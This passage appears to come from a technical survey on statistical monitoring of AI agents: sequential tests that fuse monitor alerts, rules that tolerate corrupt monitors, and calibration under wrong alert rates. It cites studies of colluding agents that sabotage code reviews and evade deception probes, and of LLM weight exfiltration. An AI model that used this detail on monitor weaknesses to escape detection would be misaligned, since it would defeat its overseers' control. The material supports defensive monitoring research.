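A monitor can send heartbeats and still send wrong alerts. If one of the twenty monitors is stuck on "alert", it adds 2.303 to the log-likelihood ratio in every window and triggers an alarm in the fourth, even if the other nineteen stay silent. A monitor stuck on "silent" does much less harm. The test takes about 9% longer under H1, because each silence changes the ratio very little and the other nineteen monitors still work.

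One remedy is to cap how much any monitor can add to the total. With a cap of 2.5, a monitor can contribute the equivalent of one alert, however many it sends. A single faulty monitor can still supply 2.5 of the 6.90 needed for an alarm, which could raise the probability of a false alarm to up to e^2.5, or about twelve, times the original limit. To keep that limit, the developer has to raise the upper boundary by 2.5, which adds about nine windows to the average delay under H1. The cap also lengthens the delay somewhat by discarding repeated alerts from working monitors.

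Another remedy is to keep a separate total for each monitor and leave out the highest ones. Suppose at most M of K monitors are faulty, and the fusion centre adds up the K − M lowest totals. Their sum cannot exceed that of any K − M honest monitors, so an alarm at the usual boundary keeps its false-alarm guarantee, whatever the faulty monitors send. A monitor stuck on "alert" soon has the highest total and drops out. If no monitor is faulty, the rule discards real evidence, and leaving out a monitor that has sent one alert delays the alarm by about eight windows.

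*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) analyses this rule for detecting a change at an unknown time. (In engineering, a "Byzantine" component is one that may report anything.) Each sensor keeps a running total that never falls below zero. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) had shown that with even one dishonest sensor, the standard method's detection delay grows in proportion to the average time between false alarms, instead of with the logarithm of that time. Going from one false alarm per thousand windows to one per million would then multiply the delay by about 1,000 instead of doubling it.

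Fellouris and colleagues compare three rules that can tolerate M corrupt sensors out of K. The simplest raises the alarm once M + 1 different sensors have each crossed a threshold, not necessarily at the same time. The second, a voting rule, requires a chosen number of sensors to be above the threshold at the same moment. The third adds up the K − M lowest totals. When false alarms must be very rare, the third rule is faster than the simplest by a factor equal to the number of honest sensors affected by the change, minus M. With twenty monitors, one corrupt and the other nineteen all affected, the factor is 18. The voting rule can match the third rule, but only if the developer knows how many sensors the change affects. A rule that adds up the highest totals does not work here, because corrupt sensors can trigger it on their own.

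The ranking reverses when honest sensors outnumber corrupt ones by only one. In simulations with three honest sensors and two corrupt ones, the simplest rule was the fastest and the rule that sums the lowest totals was the slowest. With five honest sensors and one corrupt one, the summing rule was the fastest.

*Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (Li, Mo and Hao, 2019) proves a limit on how well any test can choose between H0 and H1 when an attacker controls c of s sensors. When H0 is true, the attacker makes one group of c sensors behave as they would under H1. When H1 is true, the attacker makes a different group of c behave as they would under H0. Each group then behaves the same way under both hypotheses, so only the remaining s − 2c sensors help distinguish H0 from H1. Corrupting one sensor therefore does as much harm as removing two honest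 ones. With two of twenty monitors corrupt, a long test takes at least 25% longer than it would with none corrupt, and with ten corrupt no test works.

A voting rule reaches this limit as the error budget shrinks to zero. Each sensor runs its own test, and the fusion centre decides once s − c sensors have crossed the same threshold. One-bit messages are enough because each sensor only reports that it has crossed. However, the rule works poorly for rare alerts at ordinary error budgets. With twenty monitors and one corrupt, it needs 19 votes for an alarm, and a monitor can't vote for an alarm until it has sent at least one alert. Even if all twenty are honest and the agent is misbehaving, it takes about 260 windows on average for 19 of them to send their first alerts, compared with 24 windows for the ordinary SPRT to decide.

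Protection against corrupt sensors can also slow the test when there is no attack. Li and colleagues show that if all twenty sensors are honest, a voting rule designed for up to three corrupt ones is guaranteed only 17/20 of the full rate of evidence, so a long test could take 18% longer.

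## When only a few monitors can see the problem

The ordinary SPRT adds up the log-likelihood ratios of all the monitors, which is optimal only if the problem affects every monitor as H1 assumes. If only two of the twenty monitors in the example can detect a data leak, the lack of alerts from the other eighteen still counts towards an all-clear.

Suppose s of K monitors respond to the problem. Each of them raises the total by the H1 information I1 per window on average, and each of the others lowers it by the H0 information I0. So

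average movement per window = s·I1 − (K − s)·I0.

With I1 = 0.01407, I0 = 0.00674 and K = 20, the total has no average drift at s = 6.5. It falls by an average of 0.010 per window with six responding monitors and rises by 0.011 with seven, so at least seven must respond to keep it from drifting towards the all-clear. The responding share has to exceed I0/(I0 + I1), which is 32% here, so a developer with 2,000 such monitors would need about 650 of them to respond. Lowering the monitors' cut-offs to the middle of their scores makes I0 and I1 nearly equal, and then ten of the twenty have to respond.

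An upward drift is not enough to make the test reliable either. With seven responding monitors, more than half of all runs still end in an all-clear, though the error budget allowed only 1%. With five, the test misses the problem 82% of the time. With one, it misses 99.7% of the time and gives the all-clear after about 41 windows on average.

### The largest single total

The theorem no longer applies when we don't know which monitors respond, because each possible subset of monitors is a separate hypothesis. *Unstructured sequential testing in sensor networks* points out that the SPRT is optimal when the affected subset is known in advance, but that otherwise no single test is fastest for every subset.

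The simplest alternative keeps a separate total for each monitor and raises the alarm when the largest one reaches a boundary. Any of the twenty totals can cause a false alarm, so the false-alarm probability for each must be limited to a twentieth of alpha. The boundary becomes log(K/alpha) = log 20,000 = 9.90, which is log K = 3.00 higher than the 6.91 needed for one known monitor. If one monitor responds, the alarm takes 9.90/0.01407, or about 700 windows, compared with 490 if the developer had known which monitor to watch. Overshoot adds about 60 windows to each figure.

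In practice this rule raises the alarm after five alerts from the same monitor within 182 windows, or six within 438. Five alerts from five different monitors do not trigger it. The fusion centre therefore has to record which monitor sent each alert, whereas the ordinary SPRT needs only the number of alerts in each window.

The penalty grows slowly with the number of monitors. With 2,000 monitors and one responding, the delay before accounting for overshoot would be about 1,030 windows, less than 1.5 times the delay with twenty monitors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same arithmetic to check whether the players of a repeated game are in equilibrium. For every player and every alternative action, they keep an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the players are in equilibrium.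 They flag a deviation when any e-process reaches the number of player-action pairs divided by alpha, and their bound on the detection time grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2016) prove in *Multichannel Sequential Detection* that the ratio of such a test's decision time to that of an SPRT designed for the affected subset approaches one as the error probabilities go to zero. This happens because log K stays fixed while |log alpha| grows. At an alpha of 0.001, though, adding log 20 still raises the boundary by 43%, and the increase falls to 10% only when alpha is about one in ten trillion.

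### Harmless agents wait much longer

Not knowing which monitors can see the problem delays clearing harmless agents more than it delays detecting misbehaving ones. Before giving an all-clear, the test has to rule out the possibility that only monitor 7 responds, and the other nineteen monitors provide no evidence about that. *Unstructured sequential testing in sensor networks* shows that, for small error probabilities, the average time to an all-clear is at least |log beta| divided by the H0 information of the least informative monitor. In the example, this minimum is about 680 windows for any test that stays within the error budget for every possible single monitor, compared with 35 windows for the ordinary SPRT.

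The paper's own rule gives the all-clear once every monitor's total is simultaneously at or below log beta (−4.6). This keeps the miss rate within beta, since a responding monitor's total rarely falls that low. With twenty monitors, the all-clear takes about 1,500 windows, because at any moment a few monitors have usually sent a false alert recently.

Fellouris and Tartakovsky's simulations show a similar gap. When any subset of channels might carry a signal, their test took about 140 observations on average to rule out a signal. When they set it up for a signal in exactly nine channels, it took 11. A developer whose agents finish their work within a few hundred windows would usually get no all-clear from a test that covers a single unknown monitor.

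### The average of the likelihood ratios

The fusion centre can average the monitors' likelihood ratios instead of using the largest total. It converts each total back into a likelihood ratio and raises the alarm when the average reaches 1/alpha. Under H0 the average has an expected value of 1 at every step, which limits the false-alarm probability to alpha. The log K penalty remains, because a single responding monitor needs a ratio of K/alpha to raise the average to 1/alpha on its own.

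This rule is never slower than the largest-total rule with its boundary of log(K/alpha), because when one ratio reaches K/alpha, the average is at least 1/alpha. It can be faster, since two monitors with ratios of 10,000 each are enough, but in the example the difference is small.

The developer can give the monitors unequal weights that add up to 1, and the penalty for monitor i becomes log(1/weight). Giving one monitor half the total weight cuts its penalty from 213 windows to 49. If the other nineteen split the remaining half equally, the penalty for each rises to about 260 windows. *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses* (2012) finds weights that nearly minimise the information the test has to collect before it stops, in the worst case over the possible locations of the signal.

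The developer can also assign weights to groups of monitors. If the developer has sorted the monitors into five groups by the data they read, and a problem affects one whole group, the penalty is log 5 = 1.6. Two responding network monitors would then trigger the alarm in about 300 windows, ignoring overshoot. If the developer knew only that some pair would respond, the test would have to cover all 190 possible pairs, and the delay would be about 430 windows.

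### The sum of the top few

When several monitors respond, a rule that relies on one of them ignores the evidence from the rest. Fellouris and Tartakovsky instead add up the m highest totals, counting any negative total as zero. This sum equals the largest log-likelihood ratio over all subsets of up to m monitors, so the fusion centre can find the best subset by sorting the totals instead of checking every subset. The boundary is log(N/alpha), where N is the number of such subsets.

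For m = 5 and twenty monitors, there are 21,699 subsets of one to five monitors, and the boundary is 16.9. Evidence from the responding monitors adds up, so the test reaches the boundary in about 240 windows when five respond, compared with about 1,260 when only one does.

With m = 20, the rule adds up every positive total, and the boundary is 20.8. *Unstructured sequential testing in sensor networks* uses the same sum but takes a more conservative boundary from the distribution of the highest value each total ever reaches under H0. For twenty monitors that boundary is 36.7, and a single responding monitor would need over 1,100 extra windows to reach it. But the higher boundary remains valid when the fusion centre has only out-of-date totals. In that paper's version of level-triggered sampling, sensors report only rises of Delta in their totals, so a quiet monitor cannot lower the sum.

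These boundaries are all set for the worst case of how the subsets overlap. In Fellouris and Tartakovsky's simulations with no information about the subset, the false-alarm probability was about a tenth of the permitted level for the maximum over subsets and about a third for their averaging test. A developer can simulate the system under H0 and lower the boundary until the false-alarm probability reaches the permitted level.

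### A prior chance for each monitor

The mixture rule assumes that the problem affects each monitor independently with probability π. Monitor i contributes the factor 1 − π + π·L(i), where L(i) is its likelihood ratio so far. The fusion centre multiplies these factors over all the monitors and raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/alpha. With π = 1, this is the ordinary SPRT.

The rule works because a monitor's factor cannot fall below 1 − π, however long the monitor stays silent. With π = 5%, nineteen silent monitors can lower the log of the product by at most 0.97, whereas in the ordinary SPRT they lower the total by another 0.17 in every window, without limit. The rule deducts log(1/π) = 3.0 from a responding monitor's log factor once, and after that nearly all its evidence counts.

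Fellouris and Tartakovsky suggest setting π = m/K if exactly m monitors will respond, and π = m/(2K) if at most m will. The calculation needs only one multiplication per monitor, even though it covers more than a million subsets.

The table compares the rules in the twenty-monitor example with alpha = 0.001. The delays are approximate and include overshoot. The rule in the last row averages the ordinary SPRT's likelihood ratio with the mean of the monitors' separate ratios, and raises the alarm when the result reaches 1/alpha.

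| Rule | 1 monitor responds | 5 respond | 20 respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT on the responding monitors only, if known | 550 windows | 110 | 28 |
| Sum of all monitors (ordinary SPRT) | misses 99.7% | misses 82% | 28 |
| Largest single total | 770 | 350 | 200 |
| Average of likelihood ratios | 770 | 350 | 190 |
| Sum of the top five | 1,260 | 240 | 70 |
| Mixture with π = 5% | 820 | 230 | 75 |
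| Half ordinary SPRT, half average | 820 | 350 | 31 |

The last rule raises the boundary by log 2 = 0.69. This adds three windows of delay if every monitor responds and about 50 if only one does, so the rule suits a developer who expects a problem to be visible either to all the monitors or to almost none. The mixture works better for problems that affect a handful of monitors.

Even a developer who knew which monitor to watch would wait 550 windows, so no rule can detect the problem quickly from a single monitor of this kind. Better monitors would help far more than a better rule would. For example, with the lower cut-off for Gaussian scores, the 700-window delay falls to about 53.

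### Results from many data streams

Most research on unknown subsets is on a related task, detecting a change that begins at an unknown time. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, note that if the sensors' evidence is simply added up, the downward drift of the unaffected sensors tends to cancel the upward drift of the affected ones. They compared several rules on 100 simulated sensors, where the change raised the mean of the affected ones by one standard deviation. They set every rule to average one false alarm per 5,000 observations. The table gives the average number of observations before detection.

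| Sensors affected | Largest single statistic | Mei's sum | Mixture assuming 10% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Mei's sum adds up the sensors' totals, none of which can fall below zero. Unaffected sensors therefore cannot cancel the evidence from affected ones, but their random positive values still add noise, so the rule needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms. It was the slowest of three rules when only one sensor was affected, even though Xie and Siegmund gave it the true size of the shift, which the other two had to estimate.

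The mixture did well even when the fraction of affected sensors was not the 10% it assumed, and guessing too high tended to do less harm than guessing too low. To protect further against a wrong guess, Xie and Siegmund ran two mixtures side by side, one assuming 2% and the other 33%. When a shift of 1.5 standard deviations affected one of 400 sensors, the delay was 17.8 observations with the pair and 23.3 with a single mixture assuming 10%.

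*Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) improves Mei's sum by filtering out sensors that do not seem to have changed. It adds up only the totals above a threshold, or only the r largest. Sensors with small totals can then send nothing with little effect on detection, which suits a network with limited capacity. *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data* (2017) criticizes this approach because its performance depends on a threshold chosen beforehand. *Asymptotically Optimal Quickest Change Detection In Multistream Data* (2018) averages over both the size of the effect and the subsets, for cases where both are unknown.

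### Finding colluding AI agents

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) applies likelihood tests for unknown subsets to groups of AI agents. In its main experiments, four agents form a committee, and some of them may secretly work together. A probe computes a deception score from each agent's internal activations. H0 is that no group colludes, and H1 is that some unknown group does.

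Maximising the likelihood over the possible groups, assuming independent Gaussian scores, gives two statistics. "Peak Suspicion" is the highest score, which suits a case where one agent stands out. "Deception Split" is the mean of the two highest scores minus the mean of the other two. It assumes exactly two agents collude, and subtracts the others' mean because the normal level of the scores is unknown.

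None of these statistics, nor the three less formal ones they tested, was best on every task and model, as the theory would suggest. The scores separated collusive runs from the others almost perfectly in a card game where agents passed hidden signals. On six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging code reviews, the best method for one large model caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The agents in these tests were told to collude. In a separate experiment where agents colluded without being told to, Peak Suspicion and Deception Split did no better than chance. No rule for combining scores can fix that, because the probes had stopped giving useful evidence.

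Rose and colleagues propose accumulating evidence over repeated interactions to improve on the 38%. They describe a sequential test but have not tried it, and two of its steps need changing. First, the test passes each score through a function designed for p-values, which turns values near zero into strong evidence. A high suspicion score would therefore count in the agents' favour unless it was first converted to a p-value. Second, when there are several groups, the test keeps a running measure of the evidence against each and acts on the smallest, so it would raise the alarm only when the evidence against every group was strong. Averaging the measures would give the same protection against false alarms and could detect a single colluding group.

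## When the alert probabilities are unknown or wrong

Every rule so far is based on known alert probabilities of 0.001 under H0 and 0.01 under H1. On a real system the developer has to estimate both, and small absolute errors in the estimates can raise the SPRT's error rates far above their intended limits.

### Why the rates are seldom known

The alert probability is harder to estimate under H1 than under H0 because real cases are rare. OpenAI's monitor found none at the highest severity level in five months. Developers therefore stage cases, for example by telling an agent to misbehave. Suppose a developer stages twenty runs of 50 windows each, and a monitor sends ten alerts in those 1,000 windows. The estimate is 0.01, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.018, and it should be wider if the staged runs resemble one another. The interval also doesn't cover unstaged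 misbehaviour, on which two of Rose and colleagues' statistics for detecting collusion did no better than chance.

Ordinary work supplies far more data, but its alert rate depends on the task. Suppose four fifths of a company's agents edit documents and trigger alerts at a rate of 0.0005 per monitor per window, while one fifth administer servers and trigger them at 0.003. The average rate is exactly 0.001, as the model assumes, but the test will raise a false alarm on about 15% of the server agents, by the calculation below. That is 3% of all agents, thirty times the budget.

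Xie distinguishes confidence, a figure that a model reports, from validity, which is whether a procedure's stated error rate holds under the conditions of use. A monitor's reported 99% confidence in its verdict is not an alert probability under either hypothesis.

### What a wrong rate does to the total

Let q be the true alert probability for the agent under watch, while the test still uses p0 and p1. The total then moves in each monitor-window by an average of

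q·log(p1/p0) + (1 − q)·log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

If the true alert rate is q, the total log-likelihood ratio moves by an average of D(q, p0) − D(q, p1) per observation, where D(q, p) is the Kullback-Leibler information for telling q from an assumed rate p. The total therefore drifts towards the assumed rate with the smaller D. With p0 = 0.001 and p1 = 0.01, the average movement is 2.3116q − 0.00905, which is zero at about q = 0.0039.

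Wald's approximation also gives the error rates. Let r be the likelihood ratio of one observation, and find the non-zero number h for which r^h has an average of 1 at the true rate:

q·(p1/p0)^h + (1 − q)·((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^h = 1.

The quantity e^(h × total) then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, so its expected value is still 1 when the test stops. If P is the probability of stopping at the upper boundary b and overshoot is ignored, P·e^(hb) + (1 − P)·e^(ha) = 1, and so

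P = (1 − e^(ha))/(e^(hb) − e^(ha)).

When q = p0, h is 1 and P is 0.1%, as intended. When the ordinary alert rate is 0.003, h falls to 0.222, so e^(ha) is 0.36, e^(hb) is 4.6, and P is 0.64/4.25, or 15%.

| True alert rate | Average movement per monitor-window | Chance of an alarm | Chance of an all-clear | Average windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0067 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 34 |
| 0.002 | −0.0044 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 49 |
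| 0.003 | −0.0021 | 15% | 85% | 68 |
| 0.0039 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 76 |
| 0.005 | +0.0025 | 69% | 31% | 67 |
| 0.0075 | +0.0083 | 95% | 5% | 38 |
| 0.01 | +0.0141 | 99% | 1% | 24 |

The alarm column gives the false-alarm probability for a harmless agent, and the all-clear column gives the miss probability for a misbehaving one. If the misbehavior raises the alert rate only to 0.005, which the twenty staged runs could not rule out, the test misses it 31% of the time. Overshoot makes the actual false-alarm probabilities somewhat lower than those listed, but not by enough to bring 15% near 0.1%.

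Stricter error targets do not protect against errors when the drift has the wrong sign. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) proves that the error probability then tends to 1 as the boundaries move outwards. For example, if harmless agents trigger alerts with probability 0.005, tightening alpha to one in a million and beta to one in ten thousand raises the false-alarm probability from 69% to 88%, because drift outweighs random variation more in a longer test.

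### Why a wrong H1 leaves the false-alarm limit intact

Errors in the two rates do different kinds of damage. Suppose p0 is correct and p1 is a guess. Under H0, the average likelihood ratio of one bit is

p0·(p1/p0) + (1 − p0)·(1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = p1 + (1 − p1) = 1.

*Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the general rule that if H0 is a single distribution, the likelihood ratio against any other distribution has an expected value of 1 under H0. This value therefore does not depend on the alert probabilities guessed for the alternative. Multiplying the ratios from successive windows keeps the expected value at 1, so the running likelihood ratio is an e-process, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value under H0 is at most 1 at any stopping time.

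Under H0, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha (Ville's inequality, 1939). If each run is stopped when it first reaches 1/alpha, the average value under H0 is still at most 1. Every run that reaches 1/alpha has at least that value when it stops, so if more than a fraction alpha of runs did so, the average would exceed 1. For an alpha of 0.001, this boundary on the log scale is log 1,000 = 6.908, almost the same as Wald's 6.898. An SPRT therefore keeps its false-alarm limit even if its H1 is badly wrong.

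Misses have no such protection. The limit on wrong all-clears depends on the inverse ratio, 1/r, having an average of at most 1 when the agent is misbehaving. If the true rate under H1 is q, that average is

1 + (p1 − q)(p1 − p0)/(p1(1 − p1)).

This is above 1 whenever the problem triggers fewer alerts than the model assumes. At q = 0.005 it is 1.0045 per monitor-window, which compounds over hundreds of observations to produce the 31% in the table. If the problem triggers more alerts than assumed, the limit on misses still holds.

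An e-process does not help with the server agents, because H0 is wrong for them. At an ordinary rate of 0.003, the average likelihood ratio of one bit is 1.018, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. With twenty monitors, the expected value of the product reaches about 11,000 after 26 windows. An ordinary rate below p0 is harmless, because it makes the average less than 1.

Independence is not essential either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves false-alarm control for yes/no safety outcomes if the probability of a bad outcome, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds p0. This condition is weaker than independence, but a harmless agent that retries a blocked command still violates it, because after the first alert the chance of another is far above 0.001.

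### Averaging over possible alternatives

Keeping false alarms within the limit is of little use if the test cannot detect the problem. For example, a test with no lower boundary might assume that the problem raises the alert rate to p1 = 0.01. If the problem raises it to 0.003 instead, the total drifts downwards and only about 22% of misbehaving agents trigger an alarm, however long the test runs.

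A developer who is unsure of p1 can compute the likelihood ratio for several candidate rates and average the results. As with the average over monitors, this keeps the false-alarm limit at alpha. With four equally weighted candidates, it reduces the evidence by at most log 4 = 1.39 units. The table uses candidate rates of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. It gives the approximate number of windows to an alarm, ignoring overshoot, when there is no all-clear boundary.

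| True rate when the agent misbehaves | Test assumes 0.01 | Average over four rates | True rate known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 78% never flagged | 330 | 270 |
| 0.005 | 138 | 102 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 29 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Averaging adds about five windows if the guess of 0.01 was right, but helps a great deal if the problem is milder. Gauthier and colleagues go further and average over a continuous range of bets against equilibrium play. The best single bet equals the size of the deviation, which nobody knows beforehand, and a bad choice removes much of the test's power. In their bound on the detection time, averaging raises the evidence needed for an alarm by a term that grows only with the logarithm of one over the deviation's size.

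Another option is to estimate p1 from the data as they arrive. The estimate for each window may use only earlier windows, since otherwise the bet on a window would depend on its outcome. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this method when an auditor searches for groups of inputs on which a model fails. The auditor bets on both which group has a problem and its failure rate, and rejects the hypothesis that the model is sound when the evidence reaches 1/alpha.

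### A ceiling for the ordinary rate

Overestimating p0 is safe but underestimating it is not, so the developer should use an upper confidence limit instead of the best estimate. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) does this in a monitor for servers that leak data through a language model's answers. For each answer, the monitor records which of seven kinds of suspicious event occurred. The method has four steps.

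1. Use 125 answers known to be harmless to define the seven events.
2. Count each event in another 125 harmless answers, and compute its Clopper-Pearson upper limit. This is the highest rate at which so low a count would still have a given small probability.
3. After each new answer, multiply the evidence for each event by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, q is the upper limit, and λ depends only on earlier answers.
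4. Average the seven results and raise the alarm when the average reaches 200.

The factor in step 3 can be written as a likelihood ratio. If λ = (p1 − q)/(q(1 − q)), the factor equals p1/q when the event occurs and (1 − p1)/(1 − q) when it does not. The method is thus a one-sided SPRT with a cautious H0 and an H1 that the monitor learns as it goes. The one difference is a cap on λ, which prevents a single answer without the event from cutting the evidence by more than half.

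The false-alarm probability is at most alpha + gamma, where gamma is the chance that one of the upper limits is too low. With both set to 0.5%, the monitor raised no alarms on 1,000 simulated streams of harmless answers for each of four models, while a rule that reacted to the first sufficiently suspicious token flagged at least 98% of them. Each model's streams resample the same 250 answers, so this is weaker evidence than the number of streams suggests. The monitor flagged every stream with a cruder type of leak after a median of 6 to 14 answers, but it missed several stealthier types within 250 answers.

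With 125 calibration answers, the upper limit on the probability of an event that never occurred is 0.056, far too high for alerts as rare as those in the twenty-monitor example. In that example, the developer would need about 200 alerts in 200,000 monitor-windows of ordinary work to put the limit at 0.0012 with 99.5% confidence. Using 0.0012 as p0 makes detection only about 13% slower.

The limit also has to apply to the work the agent is doing. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that their simplest event occurred in 41% of harmless answers from one model and 87% of those from another, and they recommend calibrating each deployment separately. For the company with document and server agents, a single limit of 0.003 would protect the server agents but make detection 2.8 times slower for all agents. Using a different limit for each group avoids most of this slowdown.

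### Huber's least favourable pair

The developer may suspect that both models are slightly wrong in unknown ways. In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber replaced each hypothesis with a neighbourhood of distributions, in which no event's probability differs from the assumed one by more than ε. Saha and Ramdas (2024) explain his solution in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*. It uses a least favourable pair, one distribution from each neighbourhood, for which the test's error probabilities are highest, so error limits that hold for this pair hold for all the other distributions in the neighbourhoods. The likelihood ratio for the pair is the original ratio clipped at a lower and an upper bound, which prevents a single extreme score from deciding the test.

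For one-bit alerts, the least favourable pair consists of the two closest rates. With ε = 0.002, H0 includes rates up to 0.003 and H1 rates down to 0.008. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 2.67 instead of 10. The test stays within its error limits over both ranges, but it takes longer. By Wald's approximation, it needs about 120 windows to catch an agent with a rate of 0.008 and about 70 for one with a rate of 0.01, compared with 24 for the original test.

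The neighbourhoods must not overlap, so ε has to be less than half the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Here that limit is 0.0045. When alerts are this rare, allowing for 1% faulty data would make the hypotheses indistinguishable.

Huber did not explain how to choose boundaries for a given alpha. Saha and Ramdas turn his clipped ratio into an e-process that raises an alarm when it reaches 1/alpha. They show that the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the distortion within each neighbourhood changes in response to earlier data. Huber's optimality result concerns error probabilities. For average running time, Saha and Ramdas cite a 1985 result by Quang, which is much narrower than Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem because it applies in the limit as the two hypotheses approach each other.

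A test built for the worst case is slower than necessary when the problem is easier to detect. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, keep the neighbourhood around H0 but learn the alternative from the data. As alpha goes to zero, their test becomes as fast, to first order, as one that knew the true alternative. The guarantee allows the test to lose up to log(n + 1) units of evidence to learning after n one-bit observations. After 1,000 observations this is 6.9, which equals the distance to the alarm boundary at an alpha of 0.001. At such values of alpha, averaging over a few plausible rates gives a much smaller guaranteed limit on the loss.

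### Learning the likelihood ratio from labelled runs

With detailed scores instead of bits, the developer has to estimate whole distributions, and the scores from successive steps depend on one another. *E-valuator* estimates the likelihood ratio of the scores directly, where H0 is that the final answer is correct and H1 is that it is wrong.

1. Collect completed runs with their scores and a label for whether the answer was correct, and split them into two halves.
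2. With the first half, train a simple classifier for each step that predicts from the scores so far whether the answer will be correct.
3. Use Bayes' rule to turn the prediction into a likelihood ratio. If g is the predicted probability of a correct answer and π the share of correct runs, the estimated ratio is (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).
4. With the second half, record the highest ratio that each correct run reached, and set the alarm threshold near the top of these values.

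The last step is necessary because an estimated ratio need not be an e-process. Its expected value under H0 can exceed 1, and because a different classifier produces the ratio at each step, successive estimates may be inconsistent with one another. Raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α therefore doesn't guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most α. *E-valuator* instead chooses the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, at most a fraction α of future correct runs will cross it. The overall false-alarm probability is then at most α + δ. This bound holds however poor the estimated ratio is, though a poor estimate makes the test less able to detect incorrect runs.

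The new guarantee requires future runs to resemble the calibration runs, and it covers complete runs, so it does not suit an agent that works indefinitely. Setting a finite threshold also requires at least log δ/log(1 − α) correct runs. The paper assigns nine tenths of the allowed error to α and one tenth to δ, so an overall limit of 5% requires 116 runs, and a limit of 0.1% requires more than 10,000.

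*E-valuator* reports experiments with three agents and six datasets of mathematics and general or medical questions. The verifiers that scored the steps were weak, with an AUC (the probability that a correct run scores higher than an incorrect one) between 0.59 and 0.70. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Incorrect runs flagged |
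|---|---|---|
| Raw score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (*E-valuator*) | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The second method's guarantee would be valid if the ratio were exact, but the method exceeded its limit on four of the six datasets, by only one percentage point in this example. The full *E-valuator* method stayed within the limit on all six and flagged at least as many incorrect runs as any other method that did so. With a 30% limit on MATH, a set of competition problems, it took an average of 5.5 steps to flag an incorrect run, while the alternatives took at least 6.8.

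Another baseline adjusted the verifier's scores so that, for instance, 30% of runs scoring 0.3 were correct. This did not control false alarms either, and the paper gives a simple example of why. Suppose 99% of runs score 0.005, 1% score 0.5, and both scores are accurate. If every run scoring below 0.01 is flagged, nearly all flagged runs will be incorrect. But correct runs are so rare that about half of them will also be flagged, so the false-alarm rate is about 50%.

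### Comparison with a single threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether such elaborate methods are worthwhile. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold, without accumulating evidence. They set the threshold from labelled runs in two ways. One limits the false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets, and the other, which is stricter, limits it for most calibration sets. They compared both with *E-valuator*, run with either its calibrated threshold or 1/alpha.

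The first experiment used MATH problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%, and a separate model scored each step of their reasoning. With false-alarm limits from 5% to 50%, every method stayed within its limit except *E-valuator* with the 1/alpha threshold, which exceeded it on Mistral at 5% and 10%. This kind of failure is expected when an estimated ratio replaces the exact one. The stricter single threshold flagged about as many incorrect solutions as the calibrated *E-valuator*. The single thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than either version of *E-valuator*.

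That contradicts the earlier finding on MATH, where *E-valuator* was faster than a calibrated threshold on the raw score. The two studies used different agents and verifiers, and they measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the incorrect runs that a method flagged, so a method that also catches difficult cases late will look slower than one that misses them.

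The quality of the scores probably matters too, judging by two further datasets that contained harmful text. On FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for this exact task, the single thresholds flagged the most harmful outputs, with a detection rate close to 100%. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers, the verifier was a general safety classifier. The calibrated *E-valuator* did best there, but no method reached 80%. Adding up evidence helps little when one bad score is nearly conclusive and more when each score is weak. One-bit alerts with a likelihood ratio of 10 are closer to weak scores.

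No rule could compensate for a poor signal. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier on the Mistral runs with the model's own confidence in its words, detection at a false-alarm limit of 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

They also chose thresholds that limited misses instead of false alarms. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but false alarms were frequent when the limit was strict. They describe *E-valuator* as able to control only false alarms, but *E-valuator* points out that swapping the two hypotheses would make it control misses. Wald's test limits both errors at once when its model is right, but neither of these methods does. Controlling misses also requires labelled examples of the problem. An answer key supplies these for mathematics, but a developer looking for stolen credentials has only the staged runs.

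### Choosing between the SPRT and an e-process

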